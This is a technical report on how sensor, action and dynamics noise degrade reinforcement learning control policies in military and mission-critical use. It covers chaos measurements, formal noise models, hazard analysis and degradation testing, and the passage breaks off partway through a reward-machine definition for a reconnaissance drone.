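# Noise Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Military and Mission-Critical Use

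## What a learned policy is and why noise can defeat it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. The method became known through games and simulated robots, and learned policies now fly fighter aircraft in tests. This report covers policies that act on sensor data or battlefield reports, not language models, which developers also train with reinforcement learning.

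A small ground vehicle whose only job is to stay on a marked spot can illustrate the basic terms. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the vehicle's position and speed, the slope under its wheels and the wear on its motors. An *observation* is the information about the state that reaches the agent, for example through a position sensor or a report from someone else. An *action* is a command to the motors. The *reward* is a score for each step, such as one point for every second spent within ten centimetres of the mark. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, which most of the work below uses, that rule is a neural network.

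Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) argue in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that in almost every real system where one would want to use reinforcement learning, observations leave something out, such as the wear on a robot's joints or the build-up inside pipes. The usual model for such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only imperfect signs of the true state.

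Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

J = the average, over many runs, of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. The averaging matters more than the discounting when deciding whether to trust a policy. A policy that holds the mark perfectly in 99 runs and drives into a ditch in the hundredth can easily score higher than one that is mediocre in all hundred. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that research papers often report only the average return. The operator of a real system may care far more about the worst case.

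Learning by trial and error takes many trials, and most of the early ones go badly, so engineers usually train the agent in a simulator. Data there are practically unlimited, bad actions do no damage, and the physics is clean and often has no randomness. Real machines, however, have imprecise sensors, delayed commands and parts that age. In this report, *noise* means any difference between the true situation and the policy's input, or between the action the policy selects and the action the machine carries out. This definition is broader than the everyday one and includes a faulty sensor, a mistaken report from a human observer, and an unexpected load that keeps the wheels from turning as commanded. Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) note in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* that the artificial disturbances in their tests can represent either a faulty sensor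 or such a load. *Nominal performance* is how well a policy does with no noise beyond that of its training, which is what tests in a clean simulator measure.

### Errors in a feedback loop

When a program that sorts photographs mislabels one, the error doesn't affect the next photograph. A policy's action, however, changes the state, which produces the next observation the policy acts on. One wrong reading can therefore affect the policy's actions long after the sensor has recovered, or its effect can vanish within a few steps, depending on the policy and the machine together.

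The vehicle on its mark shows both. Suppose it can move only east or west, and at each step the policy moves it in the direction opposite to its measured displacement from the mark, and k times as far. The vehicle is exactly on the mark when the sensor errs once, placing it one metre too far east. With k = 0.5, the vehicle drives half a metre west. The later readings are correct, so each further step halves its distance from the mark. It drives back a quarter of a metre, then an eighth, and after seven steps in total it is within a centimetre of the mark.

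If k = 2.1, the same false reading sends the vehicle 2.1 metres west. The next reading, which is correct, sends it back past the mark to 2.31 metres east, and the one after that sends it to 2.54 metres west. Each step multiplies the error by 1.1. The vehicle is about five metres off the mark after ten steps and almost thirteen after twenty, even though every reading after the first was accurate.

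In a simulator with exact readings, where every run begins on the mark, these two policies are indistinguishable because both order no movement and collect full reward. In real training, algorithms try random actions and designers vary the starting points, so a fault this crude would show up quickly, but subtler faults may not.

Even with the good policy, if the sensor always reads one metre too far east, the vehicle settles one metre west of the mark and stays there, because the reading at that point is zero. Feedback removes the effects of temporary errors but cannot remove an error that never appears as a discrepancy in the readings.

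*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) shows that whenever each step of a loop shrinks the remaining error, the total amplification of errors stays below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts. This limit rises steeply as the shrinking gets weaker, so a stable loop can still perform poorly.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives bounds that show how mistakes in a sequence of decisions differ from mistakes in single classifications. The paper studies imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. The errors there come from the policy itself, but a wrong action has the same consequences when a faulty input causes it. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert met. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, as when classifying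 separate photographs, the policy would make about εT mistakes in T steps. In the worst case it makes on the order of εT², because the first mistake can lead to situations the expert never visited, where the policy has not learned what to do. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes rises from about 0.1 to the order of 10.

When mistakes are recoverable, the extra cost no longer grows with the square of the run length T. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to then adds at most uTε to the cost of the whole run. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If even an expert could not repair the damage, u can be of order T, and the bound again grows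 with T².

### Chaos after one small disturbance

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) tested whether policies trained by current methods behave like the vehicle with k = 0.5 or the one with k = 2.1. They trained policies on seven simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of physics problems. Three are simple: moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. In the other four, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run, and a cheetah-like body has to run. They used three leading algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3, and trained for one to five million steps. Neither the simulator nor the tasks contained any randomness. They then shifted the state by one ten-thousandth of a unit and compared the disturbed run with the undisturbed one.

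Their yardstick was the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two almost identical runs move apart:

λ = the limit, for long runs and tiny disturbances, of (1/t) × ln(separation after t steps ÷ separation at the start)

The runs converge if λ is negative and separate if it is positive. For the vehicle above, λ is the natural logarithm of the multiplier, which is ln 0.5 (about −0.69) for the policy that settles and ln 1.1 (about 0.095) for the one whose swings keep growing. In a *chaotic* system, neighbouring runs diverge exponentially but stay inside a bounded region, so a walker keeps walking while which movement it makes at a given moment becomes unpredictable.

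On the simple tasks, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents, so small errors died out, but Dreamer V3 produced mildly chaotic behaviour. All three algorithms produced chaos on the four harder tasks. In one example, Young and Pugeault changed the starting angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees. The runs had clearly diverged after about fifty steps, and their total rewards varied considerably. With a controller that took no actions, the exponent was zero on every task, which suggests that the policies caused the sensitivity. The comparison slightly favours the inactive controller, because a walker that never uses its motors ends up on the floor, where small disturbances have little effect.

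These exponents suggest that better sensors would do little to solve the problem. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state are no longer meaningful. For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, λ was about 0.16 per step, so an error grows by a factor of 2.7 roughly every six steps. At that rate, an error grows ten-thousandfold in just under sixty steps. With a sensor ten times as accurate, the error would reach the same size only about fourteen steps later.

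A policy can produce chaotic movement without failing. On the simple tasks, the rewards of disturbed and undisturbed runs converged again, even under Dreamer V3, whose cart and pole kept circling within a region of high reward. On the harder tasks, the rewards diverged along with the movements. When Young and Pugeault varied only the size of a single initial disturbance to the SAC walker, some runs did very badly although the average remained good. This makes assurance difficult, because a successful test run gives little information about another run that starts almost identically. The study is limited to simulated bodies and three training runs for each combination, and its exponent, which is defined for vanishingly small disturbances, does not measure how much reward is lost under sustained noise of a realistic size.

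In a follow-up paper, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) blame the reward for much of this sensitivity. The standard reward for a walking humanoid depends on the height, angle and speed of the torso. Errors in the other dimensions of the state don't directly lower the reward, so training does little to make the policy damp them, much as nothing in the simulator above favored one value of k. Young and Pugeault then trained finished policies further with a reward that covers every observed dimension. For SAC on the humanoid walking task, the exponent fell from 0.19 to 0.003 with no loss of task performance, which is good evidence for their explanation, at least for SAC. With PPO, another common algorithm, the improvement was much smaller, and on one walker task the exponent did not fall at all. It never dropped below zero, so even the retrained policies let small errors grow, only more slowly.

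In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos*, Young (2026) goes further and argues that this unpredictability is a key reason why learned policies are so rarely used outside simulation. It is surely one reason, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine obstacles, including delays, safety limits and the difficulty of learning from few samples, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

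### What military conditions add

All of these difficulties also arise in civilian settings such as warehouses, but military use makes most of them worse and adds an opponent. According to the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2021), an autonomous system works as intended only if its data are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used in its development and testing. Data gathered in conflict tend to lack these qualities.

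Information in military operations is incomplete from the start. Smoke and terrain block sensors, radio links fail, and reports arrive late or contradict each other. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari and Cerutti, 2023) lists missing information, hostile action and unpredictable conditions among the inherent features of military operations. It calls for hardening reinforcement learning policies before they take on critical missions.

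An opponent can create noise by jamming or deception. Jamming drowns out a signal, so the policy loses an input, but a designer can at least make the loss noticeable. Deception supplies a false input that looks normal. If the false input is persistent, like the sensor that always read one metre too far east, feedback cannot correct it. Random errors partly cancel over a long run, and engineers can estimate their average effect from repeated trials. An opponent has no reason to let errors cancel, and may choose the moment and direction that do the most harm. Engineers therefore also test against the *worst-case perturbation*, the most damaging error possible within a stated limit. In a chaotic system, the worst case can be much worse than the average, as the walker's scattered rewards indicate.

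Real examples are scarce. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, and an opponent's equipment and methods stay partly hidden until they are used. In a later submission to the United Nations, UNIDIR lists the availability, quality and bias of data among the technical problems of military AI. Developers can turn to simulation, with the drawbacks already described, or to recordings of past operations. However, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a policy that learns only from recorded expert behaviour can make errors in execution that exceed its errors on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the machine would damp every disturbance without any commands. In their simulation of such a machine, sending no commands ended up working better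 than any of the learned policies. The theorem covers smooth policies without complicated randomness, and sufficiently varied recordings avoid the problem. Recordings of real operations are unlikely to be varied in the right way, because competent operators spend little time in the situations a policy would need to learn to recover from.

Conditions also change after training ends. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) names drift after deployment, a gradual loss of performance, as one of the features that existing rules for autonomous weapons do not address. Some drift comes from wear and weather, and some from an opponent who watches the system and adapts. Noise measurements may therefore be out of date within months.

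The bound uTε is reassuring when an expert could recover from a wrong action, because u, the loss from that action, then stays small. But no expert can undo an action that sends a vehicle over a cliff or kills a person. Where one action can do irreversible harm, a low average error rate is much less reassuring than it would be on a factory floor.

*Known Unknowns*, the UNIDIR study of these data problems, concludes that autonomous systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate" (Holland Michel, 2021). This conclusion is easier to defend if it means only that nobody can list the individual failures in advance. Taken literally, it would leave testing with little purpose, but engineers can still find out how often and how badly a policy fails under a stated kind of noise.

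The acceptable failure rate depends on the job. A function is *mission-critical* if the mission fails when the function fails, and safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people. In military use, a function is often both. Whether a policy is mission-critical depends on how it is used. Holding position is mission-critical for a vehicle that relays radio messages to a rescue team, but it hardly matters when the same vehicle is parked in a depot.

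Mission-critical functions in civil aircraft and spacecraft can fail through their inputs in the same way. Data safety guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes and the loss of a Soyuz rocket in 2017. In the two crashes, flight software acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. The Soyuz had launched from a new site, and its upper stage turned the wrong way because the software mishandled the stage's orientation. Both systems used hand-written rules, and a bad input or an unfamiliar starting condition was still enough to cause a failure. Replacing a learned policy's neural network with conventional code would therefore not remove the problem. But civil operators have a long record of ordinary flights to learn from, and usually no adversary is choosing the false readings.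 Regulators can also ground a fleet while engineers look for the fault, which a force in the middle of an operation may not be able to do.

Anyone who has to approve a learned policy for such a function needs to know how much a given kind and amount of noise will reduce the policy's performance. A policy is more *robust* the less its performance falls as the noise grows. The approver also needs to know how far *hardening* can improve the policy, and whether the hardened policy will be good enough for the mission. Hardening means all the training, estimation, proof, monitoring and testing done against stated noise.

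## Specifying the noise a policy must withstand

Testers need a specification of the noise before they can measure how far it degrades a policy. A usable entry gives the part of the system where the error enters, the error's form, size and duration, and the performance the policy must maintain despite it. "The policy must tolerate GPS errors" is too vague to test. For the vehicle that has to stay on its mark, an entry could specify a constant error of up to 0.3 metres in the position reading for the whole mission, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres that changes with every reading, and require the vehicle to stay within half a metre of the mark.

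### Where the error enters

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. Each factor can change independently. For example, a dirty lens changes only the sensor model, p(o | s), and mud changes only the physics, p(s′ | s, a). Wibowo and colleagues found no method that did best under every kind of change, either in published benchmarks or in their own experiments, so anyone claiming that a policy is robust has to say which factor changed.

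The result of a robustness test can depend on which factor the noise disturbs. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier comparison on balancing a pole on a cart, in which noise in the dynamics and the observations did much more damage than noise in the actions. A tester who had disturbed only the actions would have overestimated the policy's robustness. This is only one toy task, and the ranking may differ on others.

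The table gives six channels with typical military causes. Several of these causes appear in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025), which lists deceptive emissions, intermittently active radars and degraded communications among the difficulties of surveillance.

| Channel | Military cause | Form of the error | What to state |
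|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Smoke, jamming, a knocked sensor, a false signal | Independent error, constant bias, dropout, deliberate deception | Standard deviation, largest bias, longest gap, worst-case limit |
| Detected event | A mistaken report, a decoy | Missed event or false detection | Probability of each, and whether mistakes repeat |
| Action | A worn or damaged motor, a weak battery | Constant scaling, independent error | Largest shortfall or excess in movement |
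| Dynamics | Mud, wind, a changed load | Different physics for a whole run, or a gradual change | Range of conditions, or a set of possible models |
| Reward | A simulator that scores the wrong thing, false confirmation of success | Constant bias, independent error | Largest error in the score |
| Delay | Congested or jammed radio links | Fixed or varying lag | Longest lag and how much it varies |

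Detected events need extra care because a momentary error can have a lasting effect. Some policies rely on a detector, called a *labelling function*, that signals events such as "bridge reached". Its output drives a *reward machine*, a small finite-state machine that records which stage of the task the agent has reached and when it earns reward. One false "bridge reached" moves the machine to the next stage, where it stays. If each step independently has a 1 percent chance of a false detection, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

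Reward errors matter during training, or when a policy keeps learning in the field. A policy with fixed weights normally does not use the reward.

Delay has its own row because it changes the timing of signals rather than their values. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) models a degraded actuator as a multiplier that stays fixed for an episode, and notes that delays between actions and their effects would need a different formulation. Suppose the vehicle has been standing one metre from its mark, and its sensor readings are accurate when taken but arrive two steps late. The policy that orders a move of half the measured displacement (k = 0.5) overshoots a few times and settles. A policy with k = 0.9, which also settles when its readings are current, is three metres from the mark after eight steps, and its swings keep growing.

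### Three formal models

A specification also has to state whether the error within its range is random or as damaging as possible. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) classifies robust reinforcement learning by what the noise affects and how adversarial it is. Three noise models cover most cases.

The POMDP suits observation errors with known probabilities, such as random sensor noise, random dropouts and errors from a detector whose false-alarm rate engineers have measured. It consists of states, actions, observations, rewards, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a discount factor γ and observation probabilities p(o | s). The policy π must still maximise the expected discounted return J(π), but each observation oₜ follows p(o | sₜ), and the action may depend on everything observed so far. The best policy usually needs this history because a single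 noisy reading leaves the state uncertain. The POMDP is poorly suited to an opponent who is trying to mislead the policy, because nobody can specify p(o | s) for that opponent.

For that case, and for any other in which engineers can bound the error but not assign it probabilities, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proposed the state-adversarial model. The policy may see any point in a set B(s) around the true state, usually

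B(s) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε}

Here ε is the *noise budget*, the largest error that a test or a guarantee allows for. The value of a fixed policy under the worst errors then satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The policy chooses its action from the false reading ŝ, but the next state depends on the true state s. In one example, a car plans its route from a faulty GPS position and hits a wall.

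Worst-case errors can reverse the usual ranking of policies. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is optimal with clean readings gets no reward under the worst errors, while a random policy still gets some. Their follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), used a small grid with a target and some traps. The computed optimal policy reaches the target with clean readings, but if every reading may be off by one cell, the worst errors repeatedly send it into a trap. The policy was an exact table, so the failure cannot come from a neural network. Once the pattern of errors is fixed, the problem becomes a POMDP, and Zhang and colleagues computed a robust policy for it that uses the history.

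In the third model, the robust Markov decision process, the readings are right but the simulator has the physics wrong. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, write the set of possible dynamics as

𝒫(s, a) = {P : D(P, P°) ≤ ρ}

and look for the policy that maximises the minimum of J(π, P) over all P in the set. P° stands for the simulator's transition probabilities, D for a measure of distance between distributions, and ρ for the budget. Rewards get a separate set and a separate budget. This model fits mud, wind, a heavier load or a worn motor.

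The choice of D matters as much as the size of ρ. With total variation, ρ = 0.1 allows a tenth of the probability to move to the worst outcome. An action that earns 100 points with probability 0.95, and otherwise nothing, then has an expected score of 85 points in the worst case instead of 95. The Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared measures, in their usual form, only reweight outcomes the simulator already treats as possible, so even a large ρ does not add failures the simulator cannot produce. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) notes that early sets built from simple intervals captured model errors poorly, and that neighbourhoods of distributions match statistical uncertainty better.

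Robustness under one of these models is no evidence of robustness under another. Suppose the vehicle starts on its mark and each reading may be off by at most ε. It then never strays further than ε from the mark, whether k = 0.5 or k = 0.9, so the two policies are equally robust by that test. But if the readings are perfect and a replacement gearbox makes the vehicle travel 2.3 times as far as commanded, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − 2.3k. With k = 0.5 the multiplier is −0.15 and the vehicle settles almost at once, while with k = 0.9 it is −1.07 and the vehicle overshoots its mark by more at each step. Conversely, the policy with k = 0.5 tolerates any gearbox factor below 4 but cannot correct a constant sensor error.

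### Errors that persist

Two errors of the same size can do very different damage depending on how long they last. Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar (2023), in *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration*, trained a policy in simulation to push a box across a table to a target position and orientation, within 0.75 centimetres and about 9.7 degrees. The policy's readings contained two errors:

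reading = true value + error drawn once per episode + error drawn at every step

The tests covered 1,000 episodes for each combination of noise levels. Without noise, the policy succeeded in 99.1 percent of episodes and took 4.9 seconds on average. When errors with standard deviations of 0.45 centimetres and 0.09 radians were redrawn at every step, it still succeeded in 99.0 percent and took 5.4 seconds on average. When errors of the same size lasted the whole episode, success fell to 84.5 percent and the average time rose to 9.1 seconds.

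Feedback averages out errors that keep changing but not a constant error, as the earlier vehicle example showed. With k = 0.5, independent errors with standard deviation σ produce a displacement with standard deviation 0.58σ, and with k = 0.1 only 0.23σ. In the specification at the start of this section, the constant error therefore takes up its full 0.3 metres of the half-metre allowance, while the random error adds a scatter of only about 3 centimetres.

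The box results broadly fit this account. At the highest noise level, the constant error alone should exceed the tolerance in about 29 percent of episodes. In those episodes, a box that appears to be exactly on target is outside the tolerance. The policy failed in only 15.5 percent, presumably because it kept nudging the box and sometimes hit the true target by luck. Such luck may also explain why extra step-by-step noise of 0.3 centimetres raised success from 84.5 to 91.3 percent. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues similarly suggest that more varied readings trigger useful behaviour.

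An exception to the rule is a jumpy policy with k = 1.9, for which independent errors cause a displacement of 4.4σ, far more than the σ caused by a constant error. Testers therefore need both independent and constant errors.

Many real errors drift gradually from one step to the next. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) limits both the size of each error, to ε, and how much the error can change between steps. These slowly changing errors still noticeably harmed policies that earlier methods had made robust. In *TCRL* (2026), the limit on the change grows over the episode in proportion to the errors so far. A worst-case limit of ε on each reading includes drifts and constant errors up to that size, but a test that draws independent random errors at each step within the same limit will almost never produce a drift or a constant error.

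### How large a budget

The natural starting point for a noise budget is a record of the sensor's errors in conditions like those of the mission. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a budget of 3σ covers 99.7 percent of readings. But in a run of 1,000 steps with independent errors, the chance that at least one exceeds 3σ is 93 percent. Keeping the whole run within budget with 99 percent probability requires a budget of about 4.4σ. This calculation is useless against deception, because an opponent's errors do not follow the sensor's curve. The limit for deception has to come from the largest false reading that would escape the system's other checks, such as comparison with a second sensor.

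Simply choosing a huge budget hurts performance when there is no noise. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with training against worst-case observation errors on four simulated robots. Worst-case training lowered the noise-free return by 32 to 72 percent. Because ε varied across the robots, from 0.05 to 0.15, the figures do not show how the loss grows with ε on any one of them.

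Using a single ε for all sensors is convenient but unrealistic. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) took a trained policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and added a constant offset to one of its eleven inputs at a time. The undisturbed policy scored about 3,548. An offset of 0.4 in the torso's angle did not lower the score (3,584), but the same offset cut it to 1,094 when applied to the robot's height and to 415 when applied to the torso's angular velocity. The inputs also do not all share a unit, so an error of 0.4 may be trivial for one sensor and unrealistically large for another.

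Chen and colleagues instead give each input i its own limit rᵢ(s), which also varies with the situation, since a robot about to fall is more sensitive than a steady one. They look for the largest limits that keep the loss tolerable:

maximise the average of Σᵢ rᵢ(s), subject to: J(π) − J(π under the worst errors within the limits) ≤ β

The tester chooses β, the tolerated loss of discounted return. An exact solution is infeasible, so the tester uses an approximation. Across 48 combinations of robot, training method and β, the largest loss the tester could provoke stayed within β in 77 percent of cases and within 1.25β in 85 percent. In the worst cases, the loss was about three times β.

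Discounting also makes β easy to misread. For one Hopper policy with β = 40, the discounted loss stayed within the limit, at no more than 31, but the total reward per episode fell from 3,203 to 1,198, a drop that a mission commander would be unlikely to accept. The method also measures only how much noise a policy can tolerate, while a specification has to state how much noise the sensors and the opponent will produce. The method is best used to compare the two. If the GPS is known to err by more than the policy's limit for position, either the policy or the GPS is unfit for the mission.

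### Sets that shrink during a mission

A set wide enough for the first minute of a mission may be needlessly wide an hour later. Choi and Li designed a planner for a surveillance aircraft that starts with a short list of models of how a threat at each location might behave. Each model θ predicts what the aircraft will observe there and how likely the threat is to detect it. The planner prepares for the worst model in the set U that it still considers credible:

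V(s) = max over a of min over θ in U of [r(s, a; θ) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a; θ) V(s′)]

After taking action a and observing o, the planner uses Bayes' rule to make each model's new probability proportional to b(θ) · p(o | a, θ), where b(θ) is the model's previous probability. The planner discards models whose probability falls below a low threshold and commits to a single model once its probability rises above a high threshold.

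In 2,000-step simulations with twelve locations and three models, the planner with the shrinking set averaged a total reward of 9,861 and 39 detections. A planner that kept the full set throughout averaged a reward of 191 and 90 detections, and one that always used the most probable model averaged a reward of −7,782 and 241 detections. Keeping the full set led to more detections than shrinking it because the safest way to observe a location depended on which threat was there.

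These results come from a setting that favours the idea, because the true model was always on the list and the planner calculates its decisions from the models instead of learning them by trial and error. The update also only removes models. Suppose three models start out equally probable and each observation is three times as likely under one of them as under the others. Five such observations in a row raise that model's probability to 99 percent. Five misleading observations would do the same for a wrong model, and an opponent who changes behaviour halfway through could make a discarded model the right one. Choi and Li acknowledge that a set that shrinks to the wrong model can bias the policy.

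### Finding the disturbances that matter

Records of sensor errors cover only the disturbances that somebody thought to measure. Hazard analysis instead starts from the harm and works back to its causes. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control, not as chains of broken parts. Analysts list the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draw a diagram of who controls what. They identify unsafe control actions, work out why those actions might occur, and derive requirements. For *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts met regularly from February to August 2023 to apply STPA to reinforcement learning for insulin injection. They did not consider real operating conditions because the technology was still at the research stage.

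A learned policy makes the control diagram hard to draw, because one network turns readings directly into commands. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), a project with US Army funding, divides the mission into phases instead. Its example is a simulated quadcopter that delivers a package in a forest, with phases for take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The quadcopter must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and set the package down within half a metre of the target. The analysts test each phase separately, although the policy learns the whole mission at once.

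For obstacle avoidance, they identified four unsafe actions: failing to avoid an obstacle, dodging when there is none, reacting too late, and reacting too weakly. The method then calls for searching a grid of disturbances to find which ones cause these actions. The suggested ranges include sensor noise, a field of view up to half blocked, images up to five frames late, sluggish motors, fog, and wind of up to 40 miles per hour.

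The published results cover wind and obstacles. In 20 trials at each wind speed, the drone got past a tree every time in calm air and at 2.25 metres per second. Success fell to 95 percent at 4.5 metres per second, 55 percent at 9 and 40 percent at 18. In calm air, a cluster of three trees reduced success to 90 percent. The main cause of failure was avoiding obstacles too strongly or too weakly. Even in calm air, the drone came closer to the single tree than the 0.25-metre minimum, which the success rate does not show.

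Findings like these lead to an operating limit or to more training. Senczyszyn and colleagues judged the drone safe in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in training. They also added training stages with increasing wind, running 3 million steps at each level after an initial 20 million, and penalised the drone for flying too close to obstacles. Analysis and training then repeat until the policy meets the requirements.

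RL-STPA is the hazard analysis within a larger procedure, which Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) presented in slides titled *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*. The process has seven stages:

1. Set the requirements.
2. Choose the algorithm and build the simulator.
3. Define rewards, costs and safety requirements.
4. Train the policy.
5. Evaluate and validate it.
6. Compare the candidates and qualify one.
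7. Integrate it into the system and use it.

Developers repeat the work for every candidate algorithm, and experience in use leads to new requirements. The process grew out of an Army project on machine learning in safety-critical functions of armaments. Schumeg (2023) described its first phase, in which two teams spent six months on rival approaches. One approach was based on standard documentation for data and models, and the other on explicit measurements.

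According to the slides, adding wind to the training raised success from 55 to 95 percent. The gain is large and probably real, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The slides label the 55 percent condition heavy wind, but the paper reports 55 percent for medium wind and 40 percent for heavy wind. The slides don't give the number of trials, and if there were again 20, 19 successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 75 percent. The revised training also included the new penalty, so adding wind may not account for the whole gain. The policy was trained at the same wind levels used in the tests, and the slides don't report whether it still flew as well in calm air or in fog.

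### How a specification goes wrong

The wind requirement has to be based on the weather where the drone will fly. A common mistake is to base it on what the policy can already handle, which for this drone is 4.5 metres per second. If the forest is often windier than that, the policy will meet the requirement but fail on the mission.

Specifications also tend to list disturbances separately, although they occur together. Jamming can interrupt position readings and delay radio messages at the same time, and a policy that withstands either problem alone may not withstand both. Chen and colleagues leave links between inputs to later work. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) assumes that the strength of the disturbance stays fixed for a whole episode but notes that it may vary in practice, as it does when a battery runs down or a storm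 builds.

Noise specifications leave out some disturbances because nobody thinks of them as noise. For example, engineers often compress a network by rounding its numbers so that it fits on a small onboard computer, and the rounding changes the network's actions. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for their survey tested the effect of compression or of a change in how the sensors work.

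Comparing field recordings with simulator data does not reliably fill the gaps. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. In both periods 70 percent of the first images show "left", so comparing those images does not reveal that the starting probability and the camera have both changed. The fault becomes visible only once the agent moves and the picture shifts the wrong way.

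## Measuring how performance falls as noise grows

A degradation curve shows how a policy's performance changes as one kind of noise increases. To draw one, testers stop the trained policy from learning, choose one entry from the noise specification, and raise that noise in steps from zero to beyond the level they expect in use. At each step they run many episodes and record how often the policy succeeds, how long it takes, and what happens when it fails. They keep all other noise constant so that they can tell which noise caused any drop in performance.

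*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty simulated tasks with adjustable noise for such tests. The noise can be present in both training and testing, or only in testing. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the performance of standard algorithms fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the algorithms had trained without noise. Tests with unfamiliar noise are usually more informative for an approver, because real conditions rarely match those of training.

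The spacing of the steps matters because performance can collapse between two of them. With k = 0.5 and a random sensor error of 0.05 metres, the vehicle that has to stay within half a metre of its mark does so practically all the time when the constant error is 0.3 metres, and practically never when it is 0.6 metres. Finer steps are needed to see where the drop happens: the vehicle is inside the limit 96 percent of the time at 0.45 metres and 4 percent at 0.55. Its average distance from the mark grows steadily over the same range, so a plot of the average alone would not show the sharp drop.

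Running more episodes at each noise level makes the measured success rate more precise. After 100 episodes, an observed success rate of 80 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 8 points either way. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) uses 896 simulated episodes for every point on the curve, which reduces the margin at that rate to less than 3 points. The paper compares a learned flight controller with two classical ones through nine stages of increasing disturbance, and repeats every stage with an ideal camera. The learned controller degraded much more slowly with the ideal camera, which suggests that the real camera's limits caused much of the decline. But the ideal camera also had a field of view of 180 degrees instead of 60, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

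### A reconnaissance task with false labels

Nodari and Cerutti measured the effect of errors in the labelling function, the event detector that drives a reward machine. In their motivating scenario, a small drone on a reconnaissance mission has to confirm whether a person of interest is hiding in a compound. An informant has leaked the floor plan. Thick walls interfere with remote control, so the drone must act alone. It uses an intercom to draw the person into one of two neighbouring rooms, searches both, checks the person's identity with face recognition, and leaves to transmit the result.

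The right action depends on what has already happened. In the intercom room, for example, the drone should make the call if it has just arrived and move on if it has already called. The current camera image does not settle which of these applies, so the drone needs a memory, and a reward machine provides one. Formally, it consists of a set of states U, a set of possible events P, a start state u₀, a final state u_A and two functions:

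next state = δᵤ(u, L), reward = δᵣ(u, u′)

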